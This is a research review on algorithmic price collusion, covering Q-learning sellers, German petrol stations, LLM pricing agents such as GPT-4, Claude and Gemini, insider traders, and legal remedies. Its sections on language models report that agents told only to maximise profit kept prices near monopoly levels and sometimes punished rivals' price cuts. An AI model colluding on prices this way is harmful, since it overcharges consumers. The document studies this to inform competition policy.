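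Calvano and colleagues measured success by the *profit gain*, which is 0% at the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. With two sellers, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions and stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices, cycled through prices, or both.

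To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period and then let both follow their learned policies. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54. The seller that had undercut also charged a low price in that period, and in most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

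Sellers also priced almost competitively when punishment could not have worked. In this market, even endless punishment cannot sustain the monopoly price if γ is below about 0.4. At γ = 0.35 the profit gain was 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could explain most of that. Sellers with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish, also made only modest gains.

Learning was far too slow for most markets. At one typical setting it took 850,000 periods, or eight years if prices change every five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Training in a simulator would help less than it does in Stratego. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers trained in different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

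### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, which would confound a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict whether each station adopted it.

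A 2020 working-paper version by Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

The results suggest that the programs affected each other, because stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had merely found better prices for given demand. But the researchers could not inspect the software, and a simple rule to match every price cut within minutes could produce the same pattern, because rivals would have almost no time to profit from undercutting.

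### Punishment or incomplete learning

High prices can also arise because learners underestimate the profit from price cuts. Suppose a seller tries a cut while its rival is charging very little. The cut earns a poor profit, so its estimated value falls. As exploration fades, the seller rarely tries that cut again, and the estimate stays low even after the rival has raised its price and the cut would be profitable. Economists call this *spurious* collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists conditions that earlier research found to favour it: little exploration, updates only for the price charged, and frequent periods in which the sellers charge the same price. John Asker and colleagues showed that short-sighted learners reach competitive prices if they also update the values of prices they did not charge.

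Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, argue that the sellers in the 2020 experiment were stuck too. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same response to a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival also charged less, usually about 1.51 instead of 1.78. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. A real threat of punishment also failed to deter most sellers. When they matched each seller with a program that held a high price but would punish the first cut forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.

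Their strongest evidence comes from solving the MDP that each seller faced once its rival had stopped learning. The best policy earned 17.5% more on average than the learned one, and both sellers were already playing a best response in only one pair. Calvano and colleagues had reported a Nash equilibrium in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned policy. A longer plan can be profitable even if its first step alone is not, because it can respond better to the rival's retaliation. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the best policy still earned 10.4% more than the learned one.

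Other 2026 papers accept that Q-learners punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running markets, forced a price cut in one copy and compared the two. A rival that only maximised its current profit would have matched 29% to 44% of the cut. Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, go further and assume that learned policies form a *penal code*, a set of punishments that each player would find it worthwhile to carry out. This assumption fits poorly with the original experiment, where the policies very rarely met that standard. Their proposed remedy lowers a seller's reward when its prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut. It greatly reduced collusion, but it also pushed sellers towards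 competitive prices in another way, so the result does not isolate the role of punishment. The remedy would also penalize a seller that follows a rival's price cut for ordinary competitive reasons.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that most of these pairs have not reached an equilibrium, and that a rival with better software could exploit them. Their other tests are less decisive, because a punishment rule may treat any departure from the usual prices as a breach, and successful colluders would also return to high prices after a price war. Incomplete exploration alone does not explain why sellers with a low discount factor learned nearly competitive prices in the same market, although changing the discount factor also alters how fast the estimates move. Most likely, retaliation discourages simple price cuts, and the sellers stopped exploring before they found the more complex plans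 that would have raised their profits.

If so, replacing one seller's software should bring prices down, at least for a while. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different pairs and didn't let them learn further, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the equilibrium and monopoly levels to 13%.

### Language models as sellers

Language models come with general knowledge of markets and need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation, give the demand formula or say that the competitor was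 a program.

The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, 21 times each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium, but the first led to higher prices and total profits close to the monopoly level. The main results held for the newer GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, with prices above the equilibrium in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second.

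Few of GPT-4's notes mentioned price wars, and most of those that did advised avoiding them. To test whether such notes mattered, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier period and replaced the model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that the notes influenced its prices, but it does not show that the rival would have punished a price cut.

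Fish and colleagues also found that each seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they read as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model that had been told to consider only the current period and so had no reason to punish a rival. When they tested nine prompted models with forced price cuts, only GPT-5.2 punished the cuts. Several others wrote about price wars but never started one. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, yet prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions.

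Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals, and afterwards paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each rival. Profits are multiples of the equilibrium profit, and the last column gives the gain from a 10% cut, measured in periods of equilibrium profit.

| Rival in training | What the model learned | Profit with a copy | Gain from a 10% cut |
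|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed markup to cost | about 1.05 | no clear gain or loss |
| A program that copied its last price | Charge a high price and ignore cuts | 1.50 | +0.39 |
| A program that often undercut | Copy the rival's last price | 1.49 | −0.18 |

The last two pairs charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits, so an investigator with only their market data could not have told them apart. But only the sellers in the last pair would have lost money by cutting prices, and even they could have profited from cuts of up to 5%. Just four of nine training runs against the undercutting program produced pairs that earned high profits and made a 10% cut unprofitable.

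A costly price war against that program would have earned more than matching its cuts, because it would have stopped the undercutting. The model never learned to start a price war because it hardly ever tried one. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

### Sellers that differ

Most of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself or with one trained alongside it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers differ, mostly using the language model DeepSeek-R1.

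| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| A patient model and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |

Future punishment deters a short-sighted seller less, and a seller that sees little of its rival's pricing cannot reliably detect a price cut. Differences in model size did not matter, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices also fell as the number of sellers rose, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient models to 11% with four and 3% with five.

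Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, each run by an inexpensive model from one of four companies. Sellers in Claude-only markets captured 79% of the possible gain from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted so high that customers left. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the single-model results would suggest, while those that included Claude tended to be less collusive than those results would suggest. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

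These results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues. Lee's sellers all had the same instructions and information and differed only in the model, much like the larger and smaller models in the earlier study. A competition authority that wanted to use variety among sellers would therefore get more from differences in their aims and data than from requiring them to buy from different AI companies.

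In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because its rivals charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, so its rivals could profit from its high prices with little risk of punishment.

Prices also depend on how a firm uses a model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies identical goods, where the one-shot equilibrium price is close to cost. Models that chose a price every period after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and set probabilities for the next 25 prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When models with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high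 price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both ended up charging more than cost.

Most conventional learning programs in the same study approached competitive prices, though some needed millions of periods. Theory explains part of this. Two sellers in this market can charge high prices even if both have low regret against the best fixed strategy, the measure used for poker programs. Under a stricter test, *swap regret*, a seller passes only if it would have gained little or nothing by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If both sellers pass this test, their average profits can be no more than the margin from a single price step above cost.

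### Traders who hold back

Informed traders can also gain by competing less hard, because in Kyle's model their orders move the price against them. In equilibrium in Tran and Yu's version, two insiders each order 0.71 shares for every dollar the share is undervalued. If they colluded, each would order 0.53 shares and earn an eighth more.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied Q-learning traders in such a market and, according to Tran and Yu, found that the traders can hold back for two reasons. When noise traders trade little, insiders can detect and punish a rival that trades too much. When there is more noise, a bias in learning has the same effect. A large order sometimes loses heavily because noise traders happened to move the price the wrong way. The program then stops placing such orders, so its underestimate of their value lasts. If a large order does well by luck,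 the program repeats it and soon corrects the overestimate.

Tran and Yu's tests support the second explanation. Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from equilibrium orders to cartel orders, but they did not react when a rival traded more, and the rival profited from doing so. Short-sighted traders, which future punishment could not deter, traded even less. With little noise, traders reacted somewhat, but trading more was still profitable.

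### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements, so firms whose programs learn high prices independently may not break it. The best-known case concerns shared data rather than independent learning. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its rent-recommendation software helped landlords coordinate increases by pooling their confidential data. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using other landlords' current private data to set rents. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, notes the opposing argument that such software makes rents respond faster to the market and can lower them in a downturn. Courts have not treated shared software as illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. New York and California passed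 laws on shared pricing algorithms later that year. Fish and colleagues cite a Justice Department official who warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

In simulations, Garra tested three remedies that do not require proof of an agreement. A warning in the model's instructions lowered prices but left some above the equilibrium. Expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the equilibrium, and a competitor that entered the market at random times had the largest effect. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market. The test would need to include more than a single forced price cut, because a program can retaliate against one cut and still let a rival profit from a longer pricing plan.
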